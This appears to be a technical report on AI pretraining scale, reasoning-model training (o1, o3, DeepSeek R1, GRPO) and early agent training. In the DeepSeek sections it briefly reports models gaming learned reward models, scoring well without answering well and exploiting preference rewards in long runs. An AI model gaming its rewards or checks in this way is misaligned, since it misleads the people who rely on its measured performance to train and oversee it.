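| Fixing problems in real software (SWE-bench Verified, %) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all four, and human testers preferred its answers 57 to 63% of the time. But it cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)*, while GPT-4o cost $2.50 and $10 (Willison, 2025, *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*).

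In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, and solved 54.6% of the SWE-bench problems. *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* said that OpenAI would remove GPT-4.5 from the API on 14 July because GPT-4.1 was as good or better at many important tasks and much cheaper. GPT-4.5 remained slightly ahead on graduate-level science and on most of OpenAI's tests of following instructions.

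Anthropic never released its next large model, Claude 3.5 Opus. On 8 October 2024, its website listed the model as coming "later this year", but Willison (2024) noticed that by 22 October the page no longer mentioned it. Anthropic called the removal a marketing decision, according to a Bloomberg article that Willison (2024) quotes, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company still planned to release the model. There are no published scores for the model, so its absence doesn't favour any particular explanation of why the largest runs disappointed.

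Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while it was still training. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes a mixture of experts with 288 billion active parameters and nearly 2 trillion in total, and claims that the model beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests. In May the Wall Street Journal reported that engineers were struggling to improve it substantially. Nusca's *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025) reports that Meta had moved the release from June to the autumn or later. In July the New York Times reported that training was complete but internal results were poor, according to Analytics India Magazine. By August Meta had abandoned the model, according to another New York Times report summarised in Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again* (2025).

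Elon Musk's company xAI had more success with Grok 3, released in February 2025, which it trained on 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors with ten times the compute of Grok 2. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Grok 3 is now available, beats ChatGPT in some benchmarks* (2025) reports that Grok 3 beat its rivals on some benchmarks at launch. Grok 4 followed in July. Both were among the most compute-intensive models of their time, but neither ever held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

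### Estimates of training compute

Of these companies, only Meta published the model size and amount of data needed to calculate training compute. The other figures are outside estimates and could easily be wrong by a factor of two:

| Model | Date | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | $2 \times 10^{25}$ | Leaked details of size, data and hardware |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Jul 2024 | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | Published size and data |
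| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | $2 \times 10^{26}$ | Reported tenfold increase over GPT-4 |
| Grok 3 | Feb 2025 | $3 \times 10^{26}$ | 100,000 processors for an assumed three months |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Apr 2025 (announced) | at least $5 \times 10^{25}$ | Published active parameters and data |
| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | $3$ to $5 \times 10^{26}$ | Estimated processor hours |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | less than GPT-4.5 | Epoch AI's judgment |

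In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow estimates GPT-4's training compute in two ways. One assumes 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens, and the other assumes 25,000 processors running for 90 days at a third of their top speed. Both give about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. For GPT-4.5, Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that the company was aiming for "another 10x jump" and had to spread the training over several computing clusters.

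Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100 hours and cost $490 million. An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. If the chips ran at between a third and a little over half of that speed, the training used $3 \times 10^{26}$ to $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, mentions suggestions that xAI had reached $10^{27}$, but also estimates closer to $10^{26}$. Some of Grok 4's compute went into reinforcement learning, so even an exact total would not show how much pretraining had grown.

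Behemoth was only a small step up in scale from Llama 3.1 405B. By the usual rule for estimating training compute, it used about 1.4 times as much.

### What scaling laws predicted

In DeepMind's Chinchilla formula, the reducible part of the loss is whatever exceeds the constant $E$. If a developer always balances parameters and data in the best way, the reducible part shrinks with compute $C$ as

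$$L(C) - E \propto C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

With the published constants the exponent is −0.154, so ten times the compute leaves $10^{-0.154} \approx 70\%$ of the reducible loss. With the constants that Epoch AI researchers later corrected, the exponent is −0.178 and 66% remains. The corrected formula gives these values:

| | Compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
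| GPT-3, as trained | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 0.190 | 2.01 |
| Best model with GPT-4's compute | $2 \times 10^{25}$ | 0.083 | 1.90 |
| Best model with GPT-4.5's compute | $2 \times 10^{26}$ | 0.055 | 1.88 |

The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 lowers the loss by 0.107, while the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 lowers it by only 0.028. One reason is that GPT-4 used more than sixty times as much compute as GPT-3, but GPT-4.5 used only about ten times as much as GPT-4. OpenAI would have needed about a hundred times GPT-4's compute to cut the reducible loss by the same proportion again. No amount of compute could have lowered the loss by another 0.107, because only 0.083 of reducible loss remained after GPT-4.

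Orion improved less than GPT-4 had, as the formula predicts. The formula also predicts that a model of the best size for GPT-4.5's budget would reach GPT-4's loss after about a seventh of its training, so the report that Orion matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through isn't a sign of failure.

These numbers are only a rough guide, partly because OpenAI's methods had improved in the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Loss also doesn't translate directly into the ability to solve problems.

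tmychow therefore looked at benchmarks. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models in 2024, with between 1 and 405 billion parameters. They came out within eight months, so most of the differences between them should come from compute. tmychow fitted a trend to their benchmark results, extended it to GPT-4.5's estimated compute, and found GPT-4.5 on the trend or slightly above it. This is reasonable evidence that more pretraining still helped, but the trend had to stretch to about five times the compute of the largest Llama model. One reader also objected that companies had become better at post-training and might aim it at the benchmarks in question, which nobody can check without the base models.

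People based their expectations on the earlier jumps between GPT models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that training compute grew about a hundredfold between whole-numbered GPT models, and that OpenAI had probably intended GPT-4.5 to be GPT-5. Users also compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and the first reasoning models, so they saw only part of the progress since GPT-4. Sam Altman had tried to lower expectations by warning that GPT-4.5 would not crush benchmarks, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*.

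Expectations were only part of the problem. A model that follows its scaling trend can still disappoint commercially. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

### Was good text running out?

In June 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI predicted that developers would run out of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Dataconomy's *OpenAI Orion is facing scaling challenges* (2024) connects this forecast with Orion's difficulties. OpenAI had reportedly set up a team to find ways to keep improving models as new training data became scarce. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and long-time advocate of scaling, told Reuters in November 2024 that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. At the NeurIPS conference in December, he argued that pretraining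 as people knew it would end, because compute keeps growing but the supply of data from the internet does not.

The amount of text available probably didn't limit GPT-4.5. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, the best model for its compute budget would train on about 23 trillion tokens. Meta had collected more than 30 trillion for Llama 4, though these included images and video. A developer with only 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Llama 3 used, could have trained a larger model on them and reached a loss only 0.001 higher. However, that model would have been expensive to run, and a shortage of text would matter more in a training run ten times as large.

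The quality of the text is a more plausible problem, because the formula assumes that additional tokens are as useful as the earlier ones. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) reports that Meta switched in the middle of Behemoth's training from public data to pages gathered by its own web crawler, and then struggled to clean them and remove duplicates. It also reports that OpenAI measured progress during the GPT-4.5 experiments by testing models on its internal code, which was supposed to be absent from the training data. The results looked promising until the team discovered that parts of this code came from public sources, so the model had memorised them.

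Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis attribute Behemoth's failure to design and management as well as data. To save computation on long texts, Meta split them into blocks, and in most layers a token could draw only on earlier tokens in its own block. This made it hard for the model to follow a chain of thought from one block to the next. Meta also began by letting each expert choose which tokens to process. This spreads the work evenly across experts in training but works badly when the model is writing, because each conversation supplies only one new token at a time. Meta switched to another method partway through training, and the model ended up worse than if it had used that method from the start. If this diagnosis is right, a better-run project with the same compute could have produced a much better model.

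### Cheaper improvements elsewhere

The strongest explanation for why companies stopped enlarging their pretraining runs is that they found a better use for the money. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Then reinforcement learning on long chains of thought let them use more compute productively in post-training. Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute.

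Suppose a company spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. Tripling the pretraining budget would cost another $400 million, compared with $4 million for post-training. Epoch AI calculates that with the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could match the original performance after only $20 million of pretraining. It warns that this tenfold saving is a rough figure that varies between benchmarks. The saving applies to the final training run, not to the experiments needed to develop the methods.

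OpenAI's scores for o3-mini and GPT-4.5 illustrate the difference. The small reasoning model, o3-mini, was far better at contest mathematics and at fixing software, but it answered only 15% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 62.5% for GPT-4.5. Pretraining had given GPT-4.5 knowledge that reasoning could not replace. But customers paid for programming, where o3-mini was better and cheaper.

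OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same reasoning training, but Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too long. The methods were new and needed many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and OpenAI had a limited supply of suitable training tasks. Its rivals were also gaining ground, especially in programming. OpenAI therefore applied as much post-training as it could to a smaller model and released the result as GPT-5 in August 2025. This account is an inference from outside OpenAI, but it fits the products the company released.

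Processors were scarce too. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 of them at the start of 2025, and a pretraining run of $10^{27}$ FLOP would have occupied around half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed those processors to serve users and run experiments.

### The cost of running large models

The cost of serving GPT-4.5 does more to explain why it was offered so briefly than why it scored as it did. At launch, OpenAI called the model "very large and compute-intensive" and said it might not keep it in the API. GPT-4.1, released later, was better at programming, and GPT-4.5's output tokens cost almost nineteen times as much, so few developers had a reason to pay for the older model.

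However, a large model can be useful even if it is never served to the public. Meta used Behemoth to train the smaller Llama 4 models by distillation and reported that this substantially improved their quality. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI could also have distilled a larger model into one that was cheap to run, so it is unclear how much serving costs influenced the decision to train GPT-5 with less compute.

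A small model that writes thousands of reasoning tokens before each answer can cost more to run than a large one that needs only a few hundred. tmychow expects this to make larger models attractive again, because a model that has learned more in pretraining should need less reasoning to reach the same answer.

### Did pretraining hit a wall?

GPT-4.5 is evidence that more pretraining still improves models, but the evidence also supports the view that another tenfold increase was a poor investment in early 2025. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, took a similar view. He thought pretraining was on hold until the easy gains from reasoning had run out.

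Those gains would soon require more compute. According to one estimate cited by Epoch AI, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, a company that started by using 1% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining would use equal amounts for both after eight months. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that such growth could not last much more than a year, and that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It added that it could be wrong if there weren't enough good text or training tasks.

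Google gave an early sign that pretraining could still improve models. When it released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, a project leader, credited better pretraining and post-training for a large jump over Gemini 2.5, and said he saw no walls ahead. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and pretraining can improve through better data or methods as well as more compute. Open-weight developers also returned to larger models. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has almost three times as many active parameters as DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024.

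Benchmark scores can't settle the question, because developers have changed pretraining and post-training together in each new model. A more demanding test would be a pretraining run about 100 times as large as GPT-4's, the size the Chinchilla formula suggests is needed for another improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In You's forecast, even a run half that size, $10^{27}$ FLOP, was not expected before 2027.

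## How did reasoning models come about, and how are they trained?

Reasoning models are language models trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer. In this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts questions whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. It attempts each question several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. OpenAI demonstrated the results with o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek published a detailed description of its training method in January 2025. Researchers still disagree about how much this training adds to what a base model can already do.

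### Writing out the steps

The first improvement came from changing the prompt. An ordinary few-shot prompt pairs questions with answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added worked reasoning between the two. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The sample answer lists the 5 balls he started with and the 6 in the cans, then gives the total of 11. With eight such examples, Google's PaLM solved about 57% of a set of school word problems, compared with 18% when the examples gave only answers. The higher score beat that of a fine-tuned GPT-3 that used a second model to check its solutions. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) mentions a forerunner, the "scratchpad", in which models wrote down intermediate results, mostly while working through programs.

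The written steps help because a transformer has a fixed depth. Every token passes through the same number of layers, and each layer can use only results from the layers below it. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, so if it answers immediately, it can do at most 61 consecutive steps of calculation between the question and the first token of the answer, however hard the question is. When the model writes an intermediate result, that result goes back in at the bottom layer, and the next pass can build on it. With $L$ layers and $T$ tokens of reasoning, the longest possible chain of dependent steps grows from $L$ to about $L(T+1)$. For DeepSeek-V3, a thousand tokens of reasoning raise it from 61 to about 61,000.

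The additional computation helps only if the model uses it to write something useful. When Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots in place of the reasoning, the models did about as well as with no reasoning.

Prompting left the model unchanged. In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues trained a model to reason better with a method called STaR. The model wrote reasoning for questions with known answers. The researchers kept only the reasoning that led to a correct answer, fine-tuned the model on it and repeated the process. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. STaR was already close to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but the model learned only from its successes.

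In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps to train a model that scores each step of a solution. A model based on GPT-4 then wrote many solutions to each problem, and the scoring model picked the best. This method solved 78.2% of a sample of competition problems, compared with 72.4% when the scoring model was trained only on whether the final answer was correct. The online chapter *Test-time compute* treats the result as an early sign that longer reasoning and checking along the way could help. Step-by-step labels were expensive, and DeepSeek later did without them.

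### o1 and o3

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives these scores for a single attempt at each question:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contest (AIME 2024, %) | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond, %) | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| Programming contests (Codeforces rating) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
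| Academic exam questions (MMLU, %) | 88.0 | 92.3 | 90.8 |

The main text of the announcement gives GPT-4o's score on AIME, an American high-school contest, as 12%. The gains were very large in contest mathematics and programming and small on MMLU, where GPT-4o already did well. Human judges strongly preferred o1-preview for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks.

OpenAI disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach o1 to use its chain of thought, including to correct mistakes and to try another approach when one wasn't working. It also published two charts showing that accuracy on AIME rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute used to answer. Both charts had a logarithmic compute axis, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute. Developers could also use more compute by sampling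 repeatedly. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's AIME score to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%.

OpenAI did not publish o1's training algorithm, data or size, and it showed users only a summary of the chain of thought, so outsiders had to guess at the method. OpenAI said it wanted to monitor the model's reasoning, and so did not want to train the raw chain of thought on policy or user preferences. It also cited competitive advantage. *o1 a technical primer* argued that o1 used no explicit search algorithm and had learned through reinforcement learning to search within its own chain of thought. DeepSeek soon showed that such a simple method was enough to get similar results.

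In December 2024 OpenAI previewed a successor, o3, with a striking result on ARC-AGI-1. This is a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new one. People find most of them easy, but GPT-4o scored 5%, and ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, had found only modest scores for o1. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports these results on 100 puzzles that had not been published:

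| Attempts per puzzle | Score (%) | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7 | 335,000 | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5 | 57 million | $4,560 |

Each attempt took about 56,000 tokens in both runs, and the second run scored higher because it made more attempts. A person would have solved a puzzle for about $5. The costs of the runs are estimates, which ARC Prize last revised in December 2025 using the price of a related model. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted that no cost was available for the second run at the time because OpenAI had not set a price.

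OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the test's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize could not test a version without that training. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. It scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, according to The Decoder. The preview therefore showed what a reasoning model could do with special preparation and a very large budget, but the model released to customers was considerably weaker.

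### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek described its method in full in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers began with an experiment called R1-Zero, in which they applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model of DeepSeek-V3, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The prompt asked only that the model put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. A program gave one reward for using the markers properly and another for a correct answer, which it checked against a known result or, for code, by running tests. DeepSeek did not use a learned reward model at this stage, because in long training runs the language model finds ways to score well without answering well.

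The algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question $q$, the current model writes a group of $G$ responses $o_1, \dots, o_G$, which receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each response then gets an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes 16 responses, as it did in DeepSeek's training, and that a correct one earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If four are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$. Other groups work out like this:

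| Correct responses out of 16 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 16 | – | – |

When only a few responses in a group succeed, training strongly reinforces them. The model learns nothing from a group in which all the responses succeed or all fail, so the questions have to be neither too easy nor too hard for it.

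Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right] \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ compares the response's probability under the updated model with its probability when the model wrote it. Raising $\rho_i$ increases the objective if the advantage is positive and decreases it if the advantage is negative. The clip function limits how far one batch can move the model. Once a correct response is $1+\varepsilon$ times as probable, making it more probable doesn't increase the objective further. The last term penalises drifting from a reference model, as in InstructGPT's training. DeepSeek gave this term a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the reference with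 the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could gradually move a long way from where it started.

OpenAI had trained InstructGPT with proximal policy optimization, which needs a second network, usually about as large as the model being trained, to predict the final reward from a partly written response. This is hard with a long chain of thought, because the model may later revise what it has written. GRPO needs no second network because it compares complete responses instead. In a small test by DeepSeek, proximal policy optimization came close to GRPO's results after careful tuning, so GRPO's main advantage is that it takes less computation.

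DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 16 responses to each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million responses in total. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers. (The first version of the paper, from January 2025, reported 71.0% for a single answer.) The responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not favor longer responses. Accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens.

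Guo and colleagues highlight an "aha moment" when the model suddenly began to write "wait" much more often and to recheck its work. Reinforcement learning did not create this behaviour from nothing. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that the base model's pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematical reasoning, which enabled the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select.

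### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Its training had also covered only tasks with checkable answers. DeepSeek produced R1 in four stages to fix these problems:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand long chains of thought. Most of these started as correct R1-Zero responses, which people and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote in a conversational style.
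2. It applied reinforcement learning as for R1-Zero, with an additional reward for the share of words in the right language.
3. It had the resulting model write many responses and kept about 600,000 correct, readable ones. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual answers and other tasks, and used all of them for another round of fine-tuning.
4. It applied reinforcement learning again, now with learned reward models for helpfulness and safety as well as automatic checks.

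The final stage used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because the model exploited them when they were used for longer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated to discuss R1) suggests that learned rewards were safe to introduce only after the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust.

| Test | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | R1 |
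|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (%) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval, %) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Preferred answers (AlpacaEval 2.0, %) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The four stages mainly made the model more useful and better at programming. R1 beat R1-Zero on AIME by less than one problem out of 30 and did worse on graduate-level science. The first stage lowered the AIME score by almost 19 points, and reinforcement learning then recovered most of that loss.

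DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples from the third stage to fine-tune smaller Qwen and Llama models, without reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 47.0%. Training the small model to imitate a stronger one also took less computation than reinforcement learning.

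Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the paper in September 2025, with more detail on the training data and on safety. It estimates that turning V3 into R1 cost $294,000, again at an assumed rental price and excluding the cost of V3 itself.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already writes at least occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore asked whether trained models solve any problems that their base models can't. They used pass@k, the measure from OpenAI's Codex tests, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. In one experiment, they trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters by GRPO and tested it on 821 new problems:

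| Training steps | Solved in one attempt (%) | Solved within 256 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training nearly tripled the success rate of a single attempt but slightly reduced the number of problems the model could solve at all. The same pattern appeared in other models, in programming and in problems with images. On AIME 2024, the same base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while a version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning solved 19, all of them among the 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods only make a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce. However, a distilled model, which imitated R1, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

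One objection is that a model given enough attempts can guess the right answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning for the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain of thought for five of the six clear cases. That sample is small, but the results were similar on programming problems, where correct answers are much harder to guess. Their evidence that the trained model's reasoning was already probable under the base model is weaker, because it comes from only two problems.

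A more serious objection is that they trained too little. The run in the table used 2,000 problems, so the model saw each one about 29 times, and the run produced less than a tenth as many responses as R1-Zero's training did. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) replied in *ProRL* by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a much wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. Their model solved some problems that the starting model failed on every attempt, and the gains were largest where the starting model was weak. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can take a model beyond its base, if it follows a suitable curriculum.

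*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects in the same models. After 200 steps of training on mathematics, the Qwen and Gemma models usually solved more problems in one attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task the base model rarely solved, the Qwen model improved from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Adding programming problems to the training mix reversed the direction of the change on a programming test.

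They also compared the strategies in 16 responses from each model to each of 240 questions. The trained Qwen model used fewer strategies per question than the base model (an average of 2.66 versus 3.24), but 12.7% of its responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16. On one programming question, the base model always compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 responses used a faster binary search. The base model might still use such a strategy once in a thousand attempts.

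Cheng and colleagues argue that training can widen or narrow the range of solved problems just by changing how often a model uses each strategy. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using a working approach on each attempt. It will find that approach within 1,024 attempts only about 10% of the time. If training on related problems raises the chance to 1 in 100, the model will almost certainly find it, and this will look like a new ability on a test even though the model could already use the approach. Whether an ability is "new" is therefore partly a matter of definition. The evidence suggests that short training on familiar mathematics mostly makes existing skills more reliable, and that longer or broader training can lead a model to solutions that the base model would practically never find. Greater reliability is still a large gain for someone who needs a correct answer and has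 no way to check 256 attempts.

### How far reinforcement learning scales

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used about 100,000 processor hours, 3.75% of what DeepSeek had spent on pretraining V3. Other companies scaled up this stage quickly. OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for it in o3 as in o1, and xAI made a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4, as Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, report. Their own experiments used more than 400,000 processor hours to find out how the results depend on compute. The success rate $R_C$ after compute $C$ followed an S-shaped curve:

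$$R_C - R_0 = (A - R_0) \times \frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the success rate at the start, $A$ is the ceiling that training approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. If $B = 1$, ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$ yields 91% of the possible gain, and another tenfold increase adds only 8 percentage points. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 processor hours on an 8-billion-parameter model, and its extrapolation closely matched the second half.

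Most of the technical choices they tested changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling, but a few changed the ceiling itself. Calculating the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, because small rounding differences between the program that generates responses and the one that updates the model had been distorting training. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so a developer who compares only short runs can pick the wrong method.

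Each curve describes one model training repeatedly on one set of problems, and a larger model had a higher ceiling, so these ceilings are not limits on reinforcement learning in general. Forecasts from such curves can also be less reliable in other experiments. When Cheng and colleagues fitted similar curves to their own runs, the accuracy of the forecasts of later performance depended on the training data and the subject tested.

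### How the method spread

Google released an experimental reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash in December 2024 and built reasoning into Gemini 2.5 in March 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, could either answer at once or reason first, and developers could set how many tokens it used for reasoning. Alibaba offered the same choice in its open-weight Qwen3 models that April. These companies all adopted the approach within months of o1. The closed laboratories disclosed little about their training, so outsiders cannot tell how closely it resembled DeepSeek's.

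Developers of open models published more about their training methods. Mistral's Magistral and the Chinese company MiniMax's M1 both used variants of the method that scores a model's responses to the same question against one another. In August 2025 OpenAI combined a fast model and a reasoning model in GPT-5, with a router that sent easy requests to the first and difficult ones to the second.

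## What changed when models were trained to act as agents?

Developers had trained reasoning models by rewarding answers to single questions. To train agents, they began to reward whole runs of tool calls, sometimes more than a hundred in a row. Leading models can now complete much longer tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates that GPT-4 could complete tasks that take a skilled human 3.5 minutes about half the time. For Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, the equivalent task length was at least 16 hours. Scores have also become harder to interpret, because they depend on the software around a model as well as the model.

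### From answers to runs of actions

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, manages its context and runs its actions. The harness supplies a task and a list of tools. The model writes reasoning and then a tool call, such as a command. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the text, and lets the model continue. This repeats until the model submits its work or reaches a limit. Programs such as AutoGPT put chat models into a similar loop in 2023, but those models had little or no training for it.

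A training run can be written as

$$\tau = (x, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \dots, a_T, o_T)$$

where $x$ is the task, $a_t$ is what the model writes at step $t$, and $o_t$ is what the tool returns. In the simplest case there is one reward, $R(\tau)$, at the end. The learning algorithm can be GRPO, as for reasoning models. Training changes the probabilities only of the $a_t$, because the model did not write the tool outputs.

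### One coding task

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical setup for programming. The agent works in a container, an isolated software environment that holds a project's code, its tests and the usual programmer's tools. It receives a bug report from GitHub, called an issue, and typically needs 15 to 50 actions to resolve it. Suppose that a function for merging two tables silently drops data. A successful run might go like this:

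1. The agent searches the project for the merge function and reads the code.
2. It writes a short script that merges two small tables, and confirms that some data disappears.
3. It edits the function and runs the script again. The data now survives, but one of the project's existing tests fails.
4. It reads the error message, corrects its edit and reruns the tests.
5. It submits the changed code for grading.

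The grader in *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) uses two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The pass-to-pass tests already pass and must still pass after the fix, which catches repairs that break something else. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The agent attempts each issue 8 to 16 times, which gives GRPO a group of runs to compare.

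This reward arrives late and is the same for every action in a run. If four of 16 runs succeed, GRPO gives every action in those four an advantage of +1.73, including the faulty edit in step 3. Every action in a failed run gets −0.58, even if the only mistake came at the end. Useful actions occur more often in successful runs, so training still favors them on average, but it needs many runs to separate them from bad ones.

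Long tasks also seldom succeed at first. If each of 50 actions had an independent 95% chance of being good enough, a run would succeed about 8% of the time. At 90% per action, it would succeed about once in 200 attempts. A group of 16 attempts would then usually contain no success and provide no training signal, so developers start with easy issues and move on to changes that span several files.

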